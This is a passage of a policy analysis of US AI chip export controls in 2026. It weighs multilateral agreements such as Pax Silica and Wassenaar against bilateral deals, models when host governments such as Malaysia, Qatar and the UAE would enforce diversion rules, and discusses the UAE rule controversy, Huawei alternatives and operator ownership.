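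Unlike a treaty, the declaration creates no legal obligations, and its members still have to decide what to do under it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five planned working groups: innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The last group could write a common standard for customer checks, but no published term requires it to.

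The membership also poorly matches the routes smugglers use. Of BIS's five higher-risk countries, only Singapore signed in San Francisco. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil did not, and neither did Taiwan, which makes most of Nvidia's chips. Signing did not exempt Singapore, since BIS announced the next day that it was putting the country on the higher-risk list.

#### The Silicon Highway

A related State Department project could help more directly to prevent smuggling. In August 2026 the department invited bids to build a cargo-verification system called the Silicon Highway, starting in Panama. The system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to pick out suspicious shipments, and speed up the rest. If Malaysia and Hong Kong used such a system, it might catch a crate that left one port as "computer components" and arrived at the other as AI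 servers.

But Hong Kong is unlikely to join, and Panama is far from the main known routes. The department offered up to $50 million for the pilot and any expansion to other countries. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

#### Choosing sides

The United States may also ask members for more than some host countries will give. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reports on a draft American letter warning 35 countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. The 35 had signed either the Pax Silica declaration or a separate American statement on AI. Anwar Ibrahim has insisted that Chinese companies must remain free to invest in Malaysia, so this condition could keep out the country whose customs data the group most needs. A narrower agreement on chips would not require Malaysia to choose between the United States and China.

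### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program is open to companies rather than governments. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to promote American AI technology abroad. A group of companies proposes a package of chips, servers, cloud services, AI models and applications, and the companies name the countries where they want to sell it. If the Commerce Department selects the proposal, they can get help from American diplomats and priority for government loans and guarantees.

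The order sets two main security terms. Each package must include measures to protect its AI models and systems, and the companies must follow US export controls and BIS's policies on end users. The companies already had to follow those controls, and the order does not require audits of customers or chips.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme to pursue American foreign policy goals rather than to approve deals that companies would make anyway. For example, a government lender could require an operator to accept the same customer checks and quarterly audits in every country, and demand early repayment if it didn't comply. That would create a common standard without a treaty, but only for operators that need American loans, and a Gulf company backed by a sovereign wealth fund may not need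 them.

### Why not use the Wassenaar Arrangement?

The United States already belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls and replaced CoCom in 1996. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member applies the lists under its own law and decides for itself whether to approve a sale.

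Members can change the lists only by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block new controls on technology that it or China wants. Even without Russia, the arrangement would be awkward to use against China, because members agreed in the founding document that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

Most of the important host countries are outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, although several of them base their own control lists on Wassenaar's. Wassenaar's lists cover goods, software and technology, so even a member that applied them fully would have no duty to ask who was renting a server.

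In 2024 the United States and several allies got around Wassenaar's consensus rule by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and certain chip-making equipment. BIS then let exporters ship many of these items without a licence to countries that had adopted matching controls. Governments could do the same for data centres. Each would pass its own law on customer checks, and the United States would relax its licensing for countries whose laws met a published test.

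### What could a group agreement add?

Under a common customer standard, every operator in the member countries would trace the owners and headquarters of any customer that wanted more than, say, 100 H100s, and would keep the same records. Straitline would then gain nothing by moving from Johor to Bangkok. Governments would still have to make sure that operators followed the standard.

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, offers a model. Its members assess one another's laws and enforcement. It put the UAE on its public list of countries under increased monitoring in March 2022 and took it off in February 2024, after the UAE had strengthened its controls. The list worked partly because banks around the world read it. A group of countries overseeing chips could get a similar effect if BIS, Nvidia and lenders treated a bad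 assessment as a warning sign.

Members could also recognise one another's audits. A company with data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia might otherwise face a different audit in each country. If every government accepted auditors approved by the others, the company would save money and the small number of qualified auditors could cover more sites. But operators would then have a reason to pick the most lenient auditor in the group. To discourage this, a team from another member country could repeat one audit in ten without warning. For Malaysia's 117 approved projects, that would mean about 12 repeat audits per round.

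If governments pooled their records, they could spot a developer in Beijing that split a rental across borders, for example by renting 700 H100s in each of five countries. They would need to share only the names of large customers' parent companies and how many chips each customer rents. They would also need a new rule to stop such split rentals, because each one would be below BIS's threshold.

With a shared refusal list, a Thai operator would learn that a Malaysian one had turned Straitline away. Wassenaar has a cautious version of this for its more sensitive goods. A member that approves a sale must tell the others if one of them refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years, but it can still go ahead. A chip group could apply the same procedure to customers, so that one country's mistake would not bind the others. Customers could appeal to the government that had listed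 them.

The members could also agree on how to respond to a breach. At present, if Malaysia shuts down a careless operator, the operator's customers can move to Thailand. Under a group agreement, Thailand would turn them away. The agreement should set out the steps and deadlines in advance, because if the members had to decide each case by consensus, the offending operator's government could block any action.

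### The case for separate deals

Separate deals are faster. Pax Silica's members took 11 months after their founding declaration to produce a text on protecting technology, and that text has no inspections or customer checks. In the same period, the United States changed its rules for the UAE. It announced the Qatar deal, with terms on remote access and monitoring by BIS, eight days after the San Francisco Declaration.

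The United States can also tailor a separate deal to the host's problems. Singapore has many intermediaries that order chips for delivery elsewhere, whereas Malaysia has more than a hundred data-centre projects and Qatar has a few large operators. A single agreement for all three might give Qatar rules it does not need, or leave out whatever the most reluctant government refused.

A group could also reduce American leverage. Under separate deals, the United States can slow chip deliveries to Qatar without consulting anyone else if a Qatari operator breaks the rules. In a group, host governments could bargain together for weaker checks or demand a say before the United States cut off one of them. They would see that as an advantage because American chip policy has changed several times since 2024. A country planning a ten-year data-centre project might accept stricter audits in return for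 rules that one president could not easily rewrite.

Much of this leverage comes from the supply of chips, and the United States would keep it if the group agreement left out quantities. It could still negotiate chip numbers with each country separately, while the group dealt with customer records, refusals and audits, which are much less useful if they cover only one country.

Such a group could start with only the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore's server-fraud cases crossed its border with Malaysia, and Megaspeed had a subsidiary there. The Johor operator could then learn what Singapore's register records about Straitline's owners. Thailand and Indonesia could join once the system worked. The group would still have no access to the parent company's records in Shenzhen.

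## Will a host government enforce rules that cost it money?

Enforcing American chip rules costs a host government money. The country's data centres lose Chinese customers, its officials spend time on inspections, and Chinese companies may invest elsewhere. A government that does not share Washington's worries about China will accept those costs only if it expects to lose more by ignoring violations.

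### When does enforcement pay?

A government that cares only about its own gains and losses will enforce the rules if:

chance of detection × loss from punishment > gain from tolerating diversion

As an invented example, suppose a host country would gain $100 million by letting local operators rent chips to hidden Chinese customers. If the United States found out, it would stop selling chips to the country, which would cost the country $400 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.5 × $400 million = $200 million, which is more than the gain, so the government does better by enforcing the rules. If weak audits cut the chance to 20%, the expected loss is only $80 million, and the government does better by not enforcing them.

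The host may also doubt that the United States would carry out its threat. The expected loss must then be multiplied by the chance that detection leads to punishment.

| Chance of detection | Chance of punishment if detected | Expected loss | Does enforcement pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $200 million | Yes |
| 20% | 100% | $80 million | No |
| 50% | 40% | $80 million | No |
| 20% | 40% | $32 million | No |

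In the last row, the punishment would have to cost the host more than $1.25 billion to deter it. But a punishment that large would also hurt American chip companies and damage relations between the two countries, so the host would have more reason to think the threat was a bluff.

The chance of detection also depends on the kind of diversion. An inspector who checks 297 chips at random has a 95% chance of noticing that 1% are missing, but nobody has a comparable figure for hidden remote customers. A government could therefore guard its ports carefully but ask data centres few questions about their tenants. BIS may not have the staff to make up for that. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the head of BIS has called its enforcement understaffed.

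Breaking the rules can benefit one company and harm others. A private operator in Johor keeps the rent from a Chinese customer, while all of Malaysia's data centres could lose access to chips, so the Malaysian government has a reason to police the operator. Humain, however, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, so the Saudi state would share in the gain as well as the loss.

### What can Washington withhold after the chips arrive?

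The main American threat, to withhold future chips, weakens as more of the promised chips arrive. If three-quarters of the chips in the example had already arrived, a cut-off would cost the host only about $100 million, and a 50% chance of detection would no longer deter it. Qatar's quota runs through 2028, so the United States will have less to withhold by then unless Qatar wants another quota or newer chips.

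The threat also weakens if the host wants fewer chips. Iranian attacks have damaged data centres in the Gulf, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March. A data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States under the article's assumptions of a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year.

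Withholding replacement chips would give the United States less leverage. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year recorded at one American supercomputing centre, a site that could get no replacements would still have almost 98% of its chips working after five years. Nvidia could also stop sending software updates. The chips would keep running, but the operator would miss security fixes and support for some new AI models.

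BIS could make any servicing of the chips illegal, but it has been reluctant to disrupt working data centres. Its May 2026 guidance spared "bona fide" operators for now. Holland & Knight points out that BIS neither defined "bona fide" nor said when further guidance might come. BIS can still tighten the policy, but honest operators cannot be sure whether they are covered.

Approved status is easier to withdraw. G42's approval lapses in April 2027 unless BIS acts, and BIS can remove other companies from the UAE list by issuing a new rule. According to the Federal Register, export-control law exempts such rules from the usual public notice and comment period, so BIS could withdraw the UAE's privileges as quickly as it granted them.

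None of these measures can recover a model that a customer has already trained and downloaded. They cannot recover the chips either, because no published deal lets the United States take them back.

### Would the United States punish a partner it needs?

In 2025 the United States delayed the UAE's chip purchases because officials feared China could get access to the technology, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Middle East Eye. Just Security writes that only a "first batch" had reached G42 before the rule of July 2026. But the two governments were still bargaining over terms at the time, and cutting off a partner after a breach would be a harder decision.

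The United States also needs these partners for military support and investment. Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East. The UAE supported Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and BIS values the UAE's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that UAE officials took their request for chips directly to the White House after the strikes began. A government with direct access to the White House has less to fear from a bad inspection report.

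The officials who assess the risk may not make the decision. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports that the administration ignored warnings from the Commerce Department's career staff. Its sources were three former officials and two other people.

G42's history also suggests that a company's past conduct need not stop it from getting chips. American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology that reached Huawei and helped to extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye. If the report is true, G42 gained licence-free access to chips about four years after a serious breach of trust. It had agreed in the meantime to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, so American officials may have concluded that it had changed.

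A host also has reason to doubt the threat because American officials have kept approving new arms sales to countries under investigation for misusing earlier weapons. The threat is more believable against Malaysia, which has no American base and gave no comparable help against Iran. The United States could therefore end up enforcing its rules most strictly where it has the least to lose, regardless of the risk of diversion. Automatically pausing deliveries after an unexplained loss would make this less likely.

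### The dispute over the UAE rule

Critics of the UAE rule have focused on President Trump's family business as well as the risk of diversion. They particularly object to BIS's promise to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company.

Trump's sons helped found World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024. It issues a stablecoin called USD1, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. MGX used USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC story. Stablecoin issuers typically invest buyers' dollars and keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

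A second deal involved Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of G42. He bought 49% of World Liberty Financial days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026). The Wall Street Journal made the purchase public a year later. The letter cites press reports that the Trump family received about $187 million.

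Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the UAE rule "corrupt" and asked for the commerce secretary and the head of BIS to testify. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she asked whether the Commerce Department had analysed the risk that people linked to China's military or intelligence agencies could use G42's chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule by citing the UAE's military help and its commitment to preventing diversion. The Jerusalem Post reports that the White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty Financial or the president's family. Kamlager-Dove's letter says he did not answer when asked whether Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had.

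The public evidence shows a conflict of interest but does not show that the conflict caused the decision. The war with Iran could explain the UAE's new status by itself, and eight American companies got broader approvals than G42 did. According to the CNBC story, the rule contains no evidence that the financial dealings influenced it. The promise to MGX is harder to explain, because BIS gave no reason in the rule for singling out that company.

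Warren also objects that the UAE is the only country in group A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export-control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Freifeld reports the same fact. Membership would not have required the UAE to check who rents its chips, but it would have given the United States a common standard to cite. In her letter, Kamlager-Dove asks which changes in the UAE's conduct justified the upgrade. She wrongly links the UAE's former country groups to arms embargoes, but her question is fair, because BIS praised the UAE's trade controls in the rule without naming any recent improvement.

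The dispute could weaken enforcement even if the deals had no influence on the rule. If UAE officials believe the deals protect them, they will think punishment is less likely. They may also fear that a later administration will cancel their privileges for political reasons, even if they have guarded the chips well.

### Should the terms be public?

In 2025 the White House said the UAE had promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion", according to The Cipher Brief. Outsiders cannot judge that promise because the text of any agreement with the UAE on diversion is not public. Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the Commerce Department to provide the text of any such agreements by 2 September 2026.

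Some of the secrecy protects companies' business details and the security of the data centres. The United States may also want secrecy so that Saudi Arabia doesn't demand the same terms as the UAE, although a government is unlikely to give that reason publicly.

Keeping inspection dates secret makes detection more likely, but a penalty deters only people who know about it. QAI's managers presumably know the penalties for a breach, while a small reseller in Doha considering hiding a customer may not.

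The United States could therefore publish who may use the chips, how often inspectors can visit and what happens after a breach, while keeping dates, prices and building plans secret. It could also publish yearly totals of inspections and failures, as the State Department does for its Blue Lantern checks on arms sales.

Openness might help the chip companies too. Just Security argues that opaque deals and disputes between government departments repeatedly delayed exports to the Gulf and made them look corrupt.

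### What host governments object to

American rules can stop a Malaysian company from renting out its own property to a customer that Malaysian law allows. A government may resent this even if it does not want to help China's AI companies. It also has to explain the rules to voters, who had no say in them.

Operators can lose significant business. At $2 an hour per chip, an operator that rents 5,000 H100s to Chinese companies earns about $88 million a year. Without a licence, it could rent only 757 of those chips to them, earning about $13 million. The operator loses little if other customers want the remaining chips, but otherwise it has thousands of idle chips and probably a loan to repay. The government also has to consider its wider trade with China, Malaysia's largest trading partner.

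Host governments can point out that the United States itself sells some advanced chips to China. Under its January 2026 policy, BIS can approve shipments of each product to China and Macau up to half the amount shipped to American customers. Ten months later, BIS required a licence for a Malaysian data centre to rent more than a small number of the same chips to a Chinese company. BIS can answer that the sales to China have their own customer checks, but the Malaysian government might still ask why its companies can't profit from Chinese customers as Nvidia does.

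American chip policy has also changed repeatedly since January 2025, and events in Washington can determine when it changes. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Malaysia could not have predicted such a response from its own record.

Such unpredictability makes the American threat less effective. The host in the earlier example has a 50% chance of being caught if it looks away, and would lose $400 million if caught. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that a new American rule will cut it off anyway, looking away puts the chips at risk only in the other 40% of cases. The expected cost then falls from $200 million to 0.4 × $200 million = $80 million, less than the $100 million gain.

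Slow licensing has a similar effect. *Warren Presses Trump Administration* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) quotes a letter in which Warren cited reports that BIS had stopped issuing licences on time. A host that follows every rule and still waits a year for its chips has little reason to fear a delay as punishment. If the United States promised to decide applications from well-audited data centres within, say, 60 days, hosts that failed to enforce the rules could lose that faster treatment.

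### Would strict terms push buyers to Chinese chips?

Critics of strict controls argue that host countries will buy from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, instead. Huawei was looking for foreign buyers in 2026. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported in June that the company was considering Latin America for its Ascend chips. According to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, it bid in August to supply Egypt with 2,008 of them. The State Department responded by organising a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

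Malaysia is a more important case. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reports that the government was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a $494 million project to give the country more control over national data. Choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (2026) in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, a Ukrainian account of the same report. But Wang (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the number of chips was unclear and that Malaysia had not announced a supplier.

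These cases are small compared with the American deals. Egypt's 2,008 chips are less than 1% of Qatar's quota. Malaysia's project would cost about a tenth of the $4.6 billion that Megaspeed alone reportedly spent on Nvidia hardware.

The Malaysian case is also weak evidence that strict terms drive buyers away. Malaysia was considering Huawei in September, when most Malaysian buyers could get Nvidia chips without a licence. BIS began to require licences for the country two months later. Malaysia's stated aim was control over national data, and a person familiar with the government's discussions described the choice as purely commercial. Fear of future American restrictions may have played a part. Egypt fits the argument better, because buyers there already needed an American licence.

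Huawei can replace Nvidia only to a limited extent for now. Сизов reports that its chips are still well behind Nvidia's, although its production prospects are improving. Chinese companies smuggle and rent American chips partly because they cannot get enough good ones at home, so each Ascend chip that Huawei exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers. Operators that switched to Huawei would also have to persuade their customers to adapt software written for Nvidia chips. And in May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could itself violate US export rules, so an operator that bought them might lose its Nvidia supply.

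A host does not need a perfect substitute, however. In the example with a 50% chance of detection, the American threat no longer deters the host once Chinese chips can make up more than half of the $400 million it would lose. Huawei's chips are probably far from that point for a commercial data centre in Johor whose customers expect Nvidia chips. They may be much closer for a government that needs only a few thousand chips for a project and values independence from Washington.

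If a host did switch, the United States would lose the right to set conditions at that site, and section 744.24 would not normally stop the operator from renting Huawei chips to companies in Beijing. But those chips would not be diverted American ones, and most would have come from a supply China could have used at home. Losing the host's cooperation on the Nvidia chips already in the country might do the United States more harm.

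### American operators or local ones?

The United States could avoid some of these problems by allowing chips only in data centres that American companies run. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials considered in 2025 whether to sell directly to Sheikh Tahnoon's company. They eventually did, and the Qatar deal also includes both American and non-American operators.

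| | American operators only | Local operators as well |
|---|---|---|
| Access to records | The United States can demand them from the parent company | It needs licence conditions or the host's help |
| Main risks | Hidden customers and dishonest employees | The same, plus pressure from local owners or the state |
| Response to a breach | It can order the company to cut customers off | It can mainly withhold future chips and support |
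| Host's incentive to help | Weaker, because the profits go abroad | Stronger, because its own companies could lose chips |

The United States has much more leverage after the chips are delivered if an American company runs the data centre. If Microsoft discovered a prohibited customer in Abu Dhabi, it could close the account within minutes, and the US government could penalise Microsoft at home if it refused. The host government could still seize the building in a serious dispute, but Microsoft could withhold the passwords and software needed to run its cloud service.

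American ownership does not guarantee honesty, as the allegations against Super Micro's employees suggest. An American operator can also fail to notice a Chinese customer behind a reseller such as Straitline, and it loses revenue whenever it turns away a large customer.

Local operators carry more political risk. G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so a UAE regulator would be taking a risk by reporting the company to Washington. Security is another concern. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove that it could keep a data centre secure.

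Shutting out local companies would remove much of the host's benefit from the partnership. Malaysian officials would have little reason to search warehouses and question directors for the benefit of Microsoft and Amazon. The United States could instead give local operators small quotas at first and increase them after successful audits, so that each company could always gain more chips by following the rules.

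G42 may try to move from one group to the other. UAE officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company owned mainly by American investors, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary. That would make it easier for the United States to demand records, but a change in ownership would not necessarily change who runs the data centre in Abu Dhabi. Before extending G42's approval, BIS would need to know who appoints the managers there, who holds the customer records and who can shut off an account.
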